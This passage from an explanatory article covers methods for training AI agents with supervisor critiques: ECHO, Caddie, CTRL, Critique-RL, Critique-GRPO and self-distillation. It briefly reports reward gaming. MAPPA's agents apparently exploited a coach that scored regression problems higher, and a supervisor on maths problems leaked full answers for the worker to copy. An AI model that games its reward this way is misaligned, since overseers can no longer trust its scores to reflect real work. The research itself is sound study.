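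In *SAFE* (2026), a system for checking multi-step reasoning, the supervisor reports only the first error in an attempt, because several errors may have a single cause. It gives the type of error, a diagnosis and guidance. It must name the check that failed in the diagnosis and support that finding, for example by quoting conflicting text or stating a missing fact. A true step can still count as an error if it is redundant or off topic.

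*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) goes further and defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", which is whatever a checker needs to test the claim, such as a counterexample or a violated constraint. The critique is valid only if the checker upholds it within a fixed amount of effort. In the kettle example, the witness is the delivery date in the order record, which anyone can confirm in seconds.

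Under the same definition, the critic can claim that the answer is wrong, that the question is faulty, or that the answer omits too much for anyone to check it. Suppose the shop had sent a replacement kettle, and the order record contained two delivery dates. The returns rule doesn't cover that situation, so a supervisor limited to "correct" and "incorrect" might blame the agent for the gap.

### How much to tell the worker

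The table's critique of the refund offer identifies the mistaken source of the date and leaves the agent to count the days and choose between a refund, store credit and a refusal. "Be more careful with the returns policy" would be too vague, because the agent could reread the rule, count three weeks again and repeat the offer. "The kettle arrived 43 days ago, so offer store credit" would fix the offer but leave the agent nothing to work out. Neither would help as much with the next customer, whose dates will be different.

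ECHO's prompt requires feedback closer to the vague critique. The supervisor must keep its suggestions high-level, without praising the worker or referring to details of the attempt. If the score is perfect, it writes only "none". The ban on details makes sense because the worker restarts without the first attempt in front of it, so "your mistake was in step 3" would mean little. *SAFE* guides reasoning that is still under way, so it instead requires an instruction for the single next step.

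Even in ECHO, the feedback became more specific as training went on. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the critiques by how precise they were. On WebShop, a simulated online store, general guidance fell from 62% of critiques early in training to 9% late, while critiques that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. Workers struggled with basic procedure early in training and with subtler planning later. The change is somewhat at odds with the prompt, which asks for high-level advice throughout, although a suggestion can be precise without quoting the attempt (for example, "compare the price with the budget before buying").

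Different workers also need different advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) describes a trained supervisor called Caddie. On web research questions, the smaller worker tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited most from suggestions about what to search for. The larger one tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and benefited most from being told to answer. A fixed guideline such as "always look for another source" could help the smaller worker but distract the larger one.

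### Separating the diagnosis from the fix

Some designers don't let the supervisor write the fix. In PROCTOR, one model reads the failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not propose new wording for the agent's instructions. A second model drafts a small change based on the diagnosis, and a third reviews it. Only a separate coordinating agent can apply the change. According to Wahi, the roles are split because a single model tends to choose an edit first and then invent an explanation for it. For example, a supervisor that had already chosen store credit might write that kettles are non-refundable, which would steer the agent away from a refund but teach it a false rule.

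Wahi bases this argument on months of running the system, not on a controlled comparison with a single model doing both jobs. If the worker revises its own answer, separating the two jobs needs no extra models, because the supervisor can explain the fault and the worker can fix it.

Zeng and colleagues have their supervisor write both an explanation and a corrected action. When they trained workers on only one of the two, the explanation gave better results in all eight combinations of worker and task environment. A developer who can include only one may therefore do better with the explanation.

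### When to speak

ECHO's supervisor gives feedback after the attempt is over, when it can see the whole attempt and its score. By then, the shop's agent would already have promised a refund. That doesn't matter in a simulation, but in live use the supervisor has to give feedback earlier.

Polezhaev and colleagues compare three ways to choose when the supervisor gives feedback. The system can call the supervisor at a random step within a set window, call it with a fixed probability at every step, or give the worker a tool for requesting help. The first two need no changes to the worker's prompt, but they don't depend on how the task is going, so the advice can come too early, too late or when the worker doesn't need it. With the tool, the worker decides when to ask, and it usually asks only once. But a worker that doesn't notice its mistake, like the shop's agent that seemed quite sure about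 the three weeks, has no reason to ask for help.

Li, Duan and colleagues measured the effect of timing directly. They took 1,864 attempts by two agents, tried each of four kinds of help at every step before the last, and let the agent finish each time. Intervening could only harm attempts that would have succeeded anyway. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of such attempts cut the success rate by up to 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other, depending on the kind of help.

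In failed AppWorld attempts that help could rescue, intervening worked best around the middle of the attempt, but the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. Intervening at a step marked wrong even helped less than intervening at one marked right. The "place" field of a critique therefore shows where the worker went wrong, which may not be the best point to interrupt it.

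The researchers then trained a monitor to predict from the agent's uncertainty where help would improve the result. They set its threshold so that it would interrupt only 5% to 30% of successful attempts. The monitor raised scores in all 12 combinations of environment, agent and timing (during or after the attempt), by 7.8 points on average. Intervening once in every AppWorld attempt helped one agent but lowered the other's score by 9.9 points. Building such a monitor takes a lot of computation, because developers must first rerun the agent from every step to learn where help works.

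## Turning criticism into learning

A well-timed critique may lead the shop's agent to offer store credit for the kettle. But the agent will make the same mistake with the next customer unless the critique also changes its parameters or the information it can look up. Researchers have fine-tuned workers on their successful revisions, used those revisions in reinforcement learning, turned the supervisor's judgments into scores, and stored critiques for later use.

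### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

In *Training Agents with Weakly Supervised Feedback from Large Language Models*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a supervisor only to choose which attempts to train the worker on. The worker, Yi-6B, handled requests by calling online tools such as web search. It made five attempts at each of 220 requests, and a larger model, Yi-34B, rated them. The researchers fine-tuned the worker on the top-rated 10% of attempts, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data to prevent overfitting, and repeated the cycle with the improved worker.

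The worker's accuracy on 95 other requests rose from 10.5% to 47.5%. Its supervisor, Yi-34B, scored slightly lower at 43.2%, although the gap is only four requests. The supervisor was also too lenient. When people checked 100 of its verdicts, 15 of the 50 approvals were mistaken, compared with one of the 50 rejections. To limit the effect of mistaken approvals, the researchers trained on only the top-rated attempts.

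If all five attempts at a request fail, there is no good attempt to select, so this method teaches the worker little about the tasks it finds hardest. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used written critiques to produce successes the worker would rarely reach alone.

Their worker and supervisor were both versions of Llama-3-8B. Before each action, the worker proposes five candidates. The supervisor assesses whether each one is allowed, helps with the task and avoids wasted steps, then grades it and suggests a revision. The worker reads the critiques and chooses its final action. If the attempt earns full marks, the researchers save it in two forms, one with only the actions and the other with each action paired with the critiques that came before it. Leaving out the weights and some extra training data, the fine-tuning then maximises

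$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(\tau \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a'_t \mid \tau_t, c_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the worker's probability, $x$ is the task, $\tau$ is the successful sequence of actions, $\tau_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $c_t$ is the set of critiques at that step, and $a'_t$ is the action the worker took after reading them. The first term trains the worker to do the task, and the second trains it to use critiques. The researchers also include expert demonstrations and general chat data. They run three rounds, each time fine-tuning the original model on the newest data.

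The worker with critiques averaged 74.2 across three environments, compared with 58.2 for a worker fine-tuned for three rounds on its own successes without critiques. Almost all of the advantage came from the longer tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the worker with critiques scored 78.4 and the one without scored 41.4. On WebShop the worker with critiques did slightly worse, 76.2 against 78.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that without critiques the training data fills up with easy tasks. With critiques, the number of successful attempts available for training grew from 472 in the first round to 877 in the third.

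However, Yang and colleagues measured the 74.2 with the supervisor still present. Giving the supervisor to a worker fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations raised its score from 51.7 to 62.2, so some of the lead comes from the supervisor's help during the test. They also found that leaving out the pairs of critiques and actions cut the first-round score from 68.5 to 50.4, so much of what the worker learned was how to follow a supervisor. They give no score for the trained worker on its own.

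### Reinforcement learning when every attempt fails

This kind of fine-tuning copies successes and discards failures, while reinforcement learning learns from both when the attempts' rewards differ. Suppose the shop's agent handles the kettle case four times and offers a refund each time. All four attempts get a reward of 0, so the agent learns nothing under GRPO. If a critique leads it to offer store credit instead in one attempt, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0. The store-credit answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refund gets −0.58, as in the earlier example of one right answer in four.

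Without critiques, a worker that succeeds once in fifty tries has a 92% chance of failing all four attempts, compared with 6% for a worker that succeeds half the time. Critiques can therefore help most on hard tasks.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, built a training method around this idea:

1. The worker answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
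2. If every answer is wrong, the supervisor critiques them and the worker revises them. If any answer is right, the worker skips this step.
3. The researchers score the revisions and add a small number to the group, choosing correct ones first.
4. They update the worker on the original answers and the chosen revisions together.

Training worked best with seven original answers for each revision, because a larger share of revisions made it unstable. The method keeps the failed answers and adds revisions alongside them. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. If seven answers fail with a reward of 0 and one revision succeeds with a reward of 1, the mean is 0.125, so the revision's advantage is +0.875 and each failure's is −0.125.

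The researchers first tested whether critiques could help a model solve questions it still got wrong after ordinary reinforcement learning. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. When told only that its solution was incorrect, it produced a correct revision on 7% of those questions. Adding the right answer didn't help (6.9%), but a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o raised the figure to 55%. In the example they print, the critique also explains the correct method and gives the final answer, so Qwen may sometimes have followed GPT-4o's solution instead of repairing its own. But the explanation must have mattered, since giving the answer alone achieved so little.

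They then tested the trained workers on eight sets of maths, science and general questions, without giving them critiques. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1%, compared with 42.7% after similar reinforcement learning without critiques. Most of that 4.4-point gain comes from two small maths competitions, where the worker answered nine more of 40 questions correctly on one and two more of 30 on the other. The average gain on the other six tests is 1.0 point. The gains for Llama-3.2-3B were more even, at 3 to 8 points on every test. The Llama comparison is less strict because its baseline kept the penalty for drifting from the original model, which Critique-GRPO removes.

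Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with fine-tuning on the correct revisions alone, after which Qwen2.5-7B scored only 35.2%. It scored 43.2% when they ran GRPO first and then fine-tuned it on revisions of the remaining failures. Revisions seem to be more useful as part of reinforcement learning than as separate fine-tuning examples.

### Scoring each agent in a team

When several agents share a task, a bad final result doesn't show which of them made the mistake. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) addresses this with MAPPA, in which a supervisor called a coach scores every action from 0 to 10.

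In one of their tests, three agents work in sequence on a data science problem. The Data Engineer cleans the data and saves it to files, the Modeler trains a prediction model on those files, and the Analyst uses the model to make the final predictions. All three agents start as copies of Qwen3-4B, but each has its own parameters and trains separately.

The coach sees an agent's role, the information it received, its action and any output or error messages from its tools. If the Modeler reports a missing file that the Data Engineer failed to save, the coach gives the Data Engineer a low score and doesn't penalise the Modeler. An outcome reward would count the failure against all three agents. If the correct answers are available, the coach also sees the quality of the final predictions when it scores the Analyst's last action.

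Training then gives each action the sum of its own score and all later ones. This credits early actions for what follows, but makes it harder to tell which action was at fault. If the three agents score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 after rescaling, their totals are 1.4, 1.3 and 0.6, so the Data Engineer has the highest total despite the worst action. It can still learn, on average, to save the file, because doing so would raise its total further, but the totals are a noisier signal than the coach's original scores.

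Li, Ren and Yan use REINFORCE++, which compares each total with those of the whole batch. GRPO, a related method, doesn't suit this set-up because it compares answers to the same prompt, and the Modeler's input changes whenever the Data Engineer does something different.

On six data science problems that the agents had not trained on, successful runs rose from 12 to 16 out of 24, then fell to 14 with more training. The decline was entirely on classification problems, in which the agents predict a category. Successes there fell from nine to seven in 16 runs. The coach had scored regression problems, in which the agents predict a number, up to 1.8 points higher on average. The researchers suspect that the agents learned to exploit this difference, although such a small drop could also be chance.

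A second team improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on 30 maths competition problems. With a smaller base model, it improved from 24.2% to 29.2%. Li, Ren and Yan trained each team once and reported results for the saved version that did best on the test problems, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. They also compared the trained teams with untrained ones. Reinforcement learning on final results alone might have produced some of the same improvement, so the figures don't show how much the individual scores added.

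MAPPA's agents never read the coach's reasoning, so they can't come to depend on its advice, but they also get much less information than a written critique would give them. The researchers suggest that a future coach could write the action the agent should have taken, for use in fine-tuning.

### Storing critiques in memory

Developers can also store the critiques and leave the model frozen. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have an agent answer training questions, then show a critic the agent's answer and the correct one. The critic, which uses the same model as the agent, writes an assertion restating the correct answer and whether the agent got it right, a rationale explaining why, and a reflection with a lesson for similar questions. The researchers require the restatement because the critic sometimes kept its own wrong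 belief even after seeing the correct answer.

The agent can use these critiques in two ways. With episodic memory, it retrieves the five training questions most similar to the new one, along with their critiques. With semantic memory, it reads a summary of all the critiques, usually a bulleted list of advice, alongside every question.

The researchers tested six models on seven kinds of question. Using both memories raised accuracy by an average of 8.1 percentage points compared with the same model without memory. Retrieving similar questions with their correct answers, but no critiques, raised it by 3.5 points. The 4.6-point difference is a better estimate of the critiques' contribution, because both versions learned from the same labeled questions.

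The benefit varied widely. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.6% on questions about which of two video games a particular user would prefer, because a few past choices can reveal a person's taste. Its accuracy on true-or-false medical statements rose only from 64.0% to 64.8%. Hassell and colleagues explain that those statements often depend on specific facts that don't recur in other questions. Memory lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on a list-sorting task from 38.8% to 34.8%.

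### Working without the critique

A deployed agent with memory can still read old critiques, but one trained on revisions and deployed without the supervisor can't. The agent wrote the kettle revision just after reading a warning to use the order record, and the next customer's request won't come with that warning. The agent may have learned to follow the warning when it appears without learning to check the record unprompted.

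Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer, read a critique from a much larger model and answer again, with a reward for each answer. They tested its first answers, without a critique. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, it got 35.2% right, compared with 37.3% after ordinary GRPO training without critiques.

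The simplest remedy is to drop the critique from the training input and train the worker to produce the revised answer from the original task alone. The revisions need careful wording, since one that begins "As the feedback points out" would teach the worker to cite feedback that doesn't exist. There is also a statistical problem, because the worker wrote the revisions after reading a critique, and they may be very unlike what it would write alone.

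Importance weighting corrects for that difference. It multiplies each revision's contribution by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x, y, c)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the first answer, $c$ is the critique and $y'$ is the revision. The top is the probability that the worker would write the revision from the task alone, and the bottom is its probability after the first answer and critique. Suppose the shop's agent offers store credit 5% of the time alone and 80% of the time after a critique. A store-credit answer gets a weight of 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625. The weighted average reward is then 0.80 × 0.0625 = 0.05, which matches the agent's success rate without help.

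The correction is accurate on average but unstable for long answers, because the weight is the product of one ratio for every token. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. If each is 2% more likely, the weight is about 20,000, and one answer can dominate the update. Song and colleagues found training unstable even when they limited the weights. They got better results by leaving the weights out and accepting some bias. Their update follows

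$$\left(R(y') - \bar{R}_{\text{first}}\right)\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)$$

where $R(y')$ is the revision's reward, $\bar{R}_{\text{first}}$ is the average reward of the first answers, and the last part is the change in parameters that would make the revision more likely without the critique. Comparing revisions with first answers avoids another dead end. If all four first answers fail and all four revisions succeed, the revisions have no advantage over one another, but each has an advantage of +1 over the first answers.

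Critique-GRPO also leaves the critique out when it calculates the probability of a revision, but it gives more weight to tokens that the worker would rarely have produced without the critique. If the worker alone would give a token probability $p$, the training objective uses $p/(p+0.1)$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% increases this value by 0.076, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds only 0.001. This adjustment raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 44.0% to 47.1%, although the two small competitions again account for most of the gain.

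Song and colleagues call their method self-distillation, because the worker with the critique acts as a teacher for the same worker without it. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual tokens. The worker's first answer is left unchanged, and a copy of the worker that is given the critique calculates how likely each next token should be. Training then moves the worker's probabilities towards the copy's. In the kettle case, the copy might give a low probability to "three weeks" and a higher one to the date in the order record, which would show where the reasoning should change. Jin and colleagues use a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a relevance check, because a worker can revise correctly despite useless advice.

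An early mistake can still spoil the rest of the answer, and the teacher then scores text built on a false premise. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by giving the worker the critique and having it rewrite its answer from the last error onwards. The teacher also gets the critique when it scores the new text, but the worker doesn't get it during the update. As in Song and colleagues' method, the update is only an approximation, because the worker had the critique when it wrote the new text.

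Song and colleagues instead train the worker to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, so it has a full paragraph of critique to learn from even when its answer fails. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were right when no critique was available.

| Test | Before training | GRPO without critiques | GRPO with critiques and revisions | Self-distillation | Predicting the critique |
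|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

These results are good evidence that a worker can keep what it learned from critiques after the supervisor is gone. The fine-tuned customer-service models that Zeng and colleagues tested without their supervisor also support this. Binary Matrix is an exception to the general problem, since simply rewarding both answers was almost enough there.

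Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. But on the competition problems in MATH500, the improvement over GRPO without critiques was only two to four points. The researchers attribute the much larger gains on the puzzles to the close match between training and test problems. An agent that faces unfamiliar problems may therefore gain much less than one that does similar work every day, such as a shop's agent applying the same returns rule.

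## Training the supervisor itself

However the worker learns, it benefits only from good critiques. The simplest way to get them is to prompt a strong model, but this can be expensive because the supervisor has to reread the worker's progress each time it gives advice. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 advise a frozen Qwen3-32B agent as it tried to fix bugs in real software projects. The agent's success rate rose from 8.8% to 26.8%, but the cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.28, so each bug fixed cost about $1.04 instead of $0.57.

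The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude's critiques, and trained it further to favour critiques that Claude judged correct and clear. With this supervisor, the success rates of six frozen agents rose by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. One agent's cost per task fell from $0.07 to $0.03 because it needed fewer steps.

Prompting a small model to advise another without training it saves money, but can make the advised model less accurate. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small advisor with GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with the untrained advisor, and 76.8% after the advisor was trained with GRPO. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 cases. The same method did not improve GPT-4o mini's score on MATH-500, probably because the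 advisor had no mathematical knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked.

### Rewarding the revision

A critique can't be checked against a correct version the way a worker's answer can, because two useful critiques of the same attempt may have almost no words in common. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CTRL, a method that judges a critique by the revision it leads to.

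The worker and supervisor both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, but training changes only the supervisor. The worker writes a program, the supervisor writes several critiques of it, and the worker revises the program once for each critique. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares the critiques, as it compares answers when it trains a worker.

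Few of an untrained supervisor's critiques lead to a successful revision, so most groups would contain only zero rewards. Xie and colleagues therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning. They run each program against the tests and give the supervisor a hint based on the result. If the program passed, the hint is a request for brief positive feedback. If it failed completely, the hint is a suggestion to start again, and if it failed in part, the hint contains the error message and the test that caused it. They then remove the hint and train the supervisor to write the same critique from the problem and program alone.

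The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set.

| Supervisor | Right after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

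Harmful revisions were rare overall because few first attempts were correct. But the fine-tuned supervisor caused the worker to break 38% of its correct programs, which cancelled out most of the extra repairs. GRPO cut that share to 11%. Nearly two-thirds of GRPO's improvement came from leaving correct programs alone, and the rest from better repairs.

Because the trained supervisor seldom made a program worse, the worker could use it repeatedly. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24% of the programs were correct, compared with 9.21% with the untrained supervisor.

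The trained supervisor also helped GPT-4o, a stronger programmer than the model the supervisor had trained with. GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one critique, compared with 20.97% when GPT-4o criticised its own work. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained supervisor (33.39%) than with the untrained one (35.36%).

Xie and colleagues chose a large supervisor because small untrained ones often made workers perform worse, even when the supervisors had access to the test results. A 7-billion-parameter model supervising a worker of the same size reduced the number of solved problems by a third. This drop may have been only three problems out of nine, since every figure they report for this worker is a multiple of one-ninth.

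### Rewarding the right verdict

A supervisor has to recognise when an answer is wrong and then write feedback that helps fix it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a supervisor only for the revised answer can fail to teach it to recognise wrong answers.

Researchers trained supervisors for a 3-billion-parameter worker on school maths problems, using several rewards. When the reward was 1 for any correct revision, the supervisor became too cautious. It encouraged the worker to keep its answers, which protected the right ones but left most of the wrong ones in place. When the reward was 1 for a repaired answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, the supervisor became too eager for changes, and the worker changed right answers along with wrong ones. In both cases, the supervisor got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse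 at judging the other.

CTRL's supervisor avoided this problem in programming, where it fixed more faulty programs and broke fewer working ones. This may be because, during fine-tuning, it had already learned a good deal from the test results in the hints about which programs worked.

Xi and colleagues train the verdict directly. For the first stage of training, the supervisor earns 1 if its verdict on the worker's answer is correct and 0 if not, whatever the worker does next. In the second stage, the reward is

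$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

where $r_{\text{refine}}$ is 1 if the revision is right and $r_{\text{dis}}$ is 1 if the verdict was right. A correct verdict followed by a correct revision earns 1.2. If the supervisor wrongly condemns a good answer and the worker sensibly keeps it, the critique earns only 1. A penalty also discourages the supervisor from drifting away from what it learned in the first stage.

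On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter worker answered 45.74% of problems correctly alone, 53.86% with a supervisor trained by CTRL and 58.40% with one trained by Critique-RL. The Critique-RL supervisor's verdicts were correct 85.20% of the time, compared with 71.42% for the CTRL supervisor's. Better judgment seems to make a supervisor more helpful, since one that can identify wrong answers can limit its suggestions to those.

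The separate first stage matters less than these figures suggest. With the 3-billion-parameter worker, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH. Skipping the first stage lowered the score to 47.6%. Keeping the first stage but removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second lowered it to 47.3%. Each stage can run for up to 500 training steps, so a version that skips one may have had less training. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by adding a small reward for correct verdicts to an existing method.

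### Rewarding advice given in the middle of a task

CTRL and Critique-RL deal with finished answers. An agent halfway through a task has already run searches or changed something in a customer's account, so it needs advice that fits its current situation. Polezhaev and colleagues train Caddie to give such advice by trying different suggestions from the same point in a task.

The frozen worker begins a task and pauses at a random step, which in their question-answering tasks is one of the first ten. Caddie reads everything that has happened and writes 16 critiques. The researchers make 16 copies of the situation, add one critique to each and let the worker continue to the end. The reward for critique $i$ is the average final result of its continuations,

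$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\tau^{(i,n)})$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations for each critique, $\tau^{(i,n)}$ is the complete attempt that includes continuation $n$, and $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The 16 rewards then become group-relative advantages, as in GRPO. If two of the 16 critiques lead to success, each gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Training then changes Caddie's parameters and leaves the worker's alone. If all 16 results are the same, the researchers discard the group and sample another.

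The method doesn't require anyone to mark individual steps as right or wrong, which is often hard. For example, an agent that opens an empty drawer hasn't found the object it is looking for, but it has ruled out one location.

All 16 branches share the same history, so any difference between their results comes from the critiques or from chance. Chance plays a large part because Polezhaev and colleagues normally ran only one continuation per critique. If one critique gives the worker a 60% chance of success and another gives it 30%, the better critique gets the higher reward 42% of the time, the worse one gets it 12% of the time, and otherwise they tie. Over thousands of comparisons, the better kind of advice should still earn more reward. Running five continuations per critique made training smoother but gave a similar final result, so they used one.

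The researchers also tried rewarding each critique for how much it improved on continuations without any advice. In a small trial, the supervisor improved early but later fell behind. They suggest that once most critiques beat having no advice, even a mediocre one earns a positive advantage. Comparing critiques with one another raises the standard as the critiques improve.

Caddie and its worker are both versions of Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained a separate supervisor for each of three settings. In two of them, the worker answers MuSiQue questions, which require combining two to four facts. It searches 20 supplied passages in one and all of Wikipedia in the other. In the third setting, ALFWorld, it carries out household tasks in a text simulation.

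| Setting | Worker alone | With Caddie |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, passages supplied | 21.56% | 46.88% |
| MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | 10.38% | 21.13% |
| ALFWorld | 23.79% | 49.72% |

Success roughly doubled in each setting. The gain came from the training, since an untrained copy of the same supervisor added less than two points on MuSiQue with passages supplied. The scores are for the worker and Caddie together, because the worker could ask Caddie for help up to three times per attempt.

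Some of what Caddie learned may be specific to the test. MuSiQue counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. The worker can also use only about 8,000 tokens of text, so searching for too long is risky. Advice to stop and give a short answer could raise the score without improving the research behind it.

### How far the training transfers

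A trained supervisor is more useful if it also helps with workers and tasks outside its training. Polezhaev and colleagues paired the MuSiQue supervisors with three larger workers. With passages supplied, all three workers improved by 9 to 13 points. Even Kimi K3, a far larger model than its 4-billion-parameter supervisor, improved from 38.56% to 51.00%. With Wikipedia search, the gains were smaller, from 0.81 to 6.19 points.

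Results were more mixed on new kinds of task. The supervisor trained on Wikipedia searches raised the average score in all six combinations of worker and task tested. The tasks included customer service for a shop and an airline. With Qwen3.8-27B as the worker, for example, success on the shop tasks rose from 50.31% to 58.12%. The supervisor trained on supplied passages did less well, lowering the same worker's score on DeepDive, a set of web research questions, from 48.83% to 44.53%.

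That drop is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3.6 points, so it may be due to chance. But a supervisor trained with the evidence among 20 passages would plausibly be less help on the open web, where the worker has to decide where to look and when to give up. Developers who want the supervisor's advice to transfer should probably train it in settings at least as varied as those where they will use it.

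Transfer also depends on whether the supervisor can solve the worker's task itself. When the researchers tried maths problems that need no outside information, the supervisor increasingly wrote complete solutions for the worker to copy (answer leakage). This is harder to do on a search task, because neither model has the evidence yet.

### When the supervisor goes stale

A worker that learns from critiques makes different mistakes as it improves. If the supervisor stays the same, its advice may eventually address errors the worker no longer makes. Li and colleagues call this problem staleness, and their method, ECHO, tries to prevent it by training both models at once.

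The researchers first checked whether the mistakes change during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure at early, middle and late stages, and the researchers compared the descriptions by meaning. The typical failures changed markedly between stages on WebShop and in DeepSearch, a web research environment. They also changed in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but some errors persisted throughout.

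In each round of ECHO, the worker attempts the task once and receives an official score. The supervisor writes eight critiques of that attempt, and the worker restarts the task once with each critique. GRPO then updates both models from the same eight restarts. It compares the worker's attempts by their final scores, and the supervisor's critiques by how much the resulting scores improved on the first attempt's score.

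The obvious measure of improvement would be the new score minus the old one. Li and colleagues argue that this undervalues the last few points, which are the hardest to gain, and use a logarithm instead:

$$g(s_0, s_1) = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_0 + \eta}{1 - s_1 + \eta}\right)$$

Here $s_0$ is the score before the critique, $s_1$ is the score after it, and $\eta$ is a small constant, which the researchers set to 0.1, that keeps the reward finite when the score is perfect. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a reward of $\ln(1.00/0.95)$, or 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives $\ln(0.20/0.15)$, or 0.29. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 gives −0.29, so the supervisor gains nothing from advice that worsens an answer and then restores it.

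GRPO removes part of this effect. All eight critiques in a group concern the same first attempt, so they share the same $s_0$, and dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels the difference in scale between an easy gain on one task and a hard gain on another. The logarithm still changes the comparison within a group. If three critiques lead to final scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, their advantages are −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93 with simple subtraction, and −1.31, +0.18 and +1.12 with the logarithm. The logarithm therefore about doubles the gap between the critiques that lead to 0.9 and 1.0. If a task can only be passed or failed, both formulas give the same advantages.

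When Li and colleagues replaced the logarithm with subtraction, the smaller of their two workers lost 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld. They write that the loss was larger on WebShop because scores there were closer to the maximum, but in their results this was true only of the larger worker.

The next table gives the main results for the smaller worker, Qwen3-4B. For the last row, the researchers froze the supervisor and kept the rest of ECHO the same.

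| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without critiques | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.57 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.85 |
| ECHO, supervisor frozen | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.55 |

ECHO outperformed GRPO on every benchmark, with the largest gain on DeepSearch. With a frozen supervisor, the average score fell slightly below GRPO's. The drop was largest on SciWorld, where the worker scored more than ten points lower than it did without critiques. The larger worker, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern, scoring 81.24 on SciWorld with GRPO and 72.19 with a frozen supervisor. Li and colleagues suspect that bad advice does more harm in long tasks because the worker follows it for many steps.

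This is strong evidence for training the supervisor, but weaker evidence that a frozen supervisor becomes outdated as the worker trains. The supervisor starts as an ordinary Qwen model, so freezing it also prevents it from learning to write good critiques. A supervisor that was poor from the start could produce the same final scores as one that became outdated. On WebShop, the frozen supervisor did well early in training and fell behind later, which slightly favors the second explanation. A clearer test would be to train the supervisor alongside the worker, freeze it halfway and see whether progress slows.

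Polezhaev and colleagues trained the worker itself on MuSiQue, with passages supplied, until it stopped improving at 49.69%. The Caddie supervisor trained with the original worker then added only 2.00 points, while a new supervisor trained with the improved worker added 13.88. The improved worker could still benefit from good advice, but the old supervisor could no longer provide much of it.

With Wikipedia search, however, the old supervisor added 4.75 points and the new one 3.69, a difference well within the margin of error. The new supervisor had trained only on supplied passages, so the unfamiliar setting may have offset the benefit of its better fit to the worker. Supervisors do become stale, but an old one doesn't always need replacing. Developers can tell by periodically measuring how much its advice still improves the worker's results.

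Joint training also teaches the worker to act on critiques. In ECHO, the worker corrected the problem named in a critique about 75% of the time early in training and more than 90% of the time later. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the worker's better use of advice, in addition to the supervisor's better critiques.

### Checking whether the faults are real

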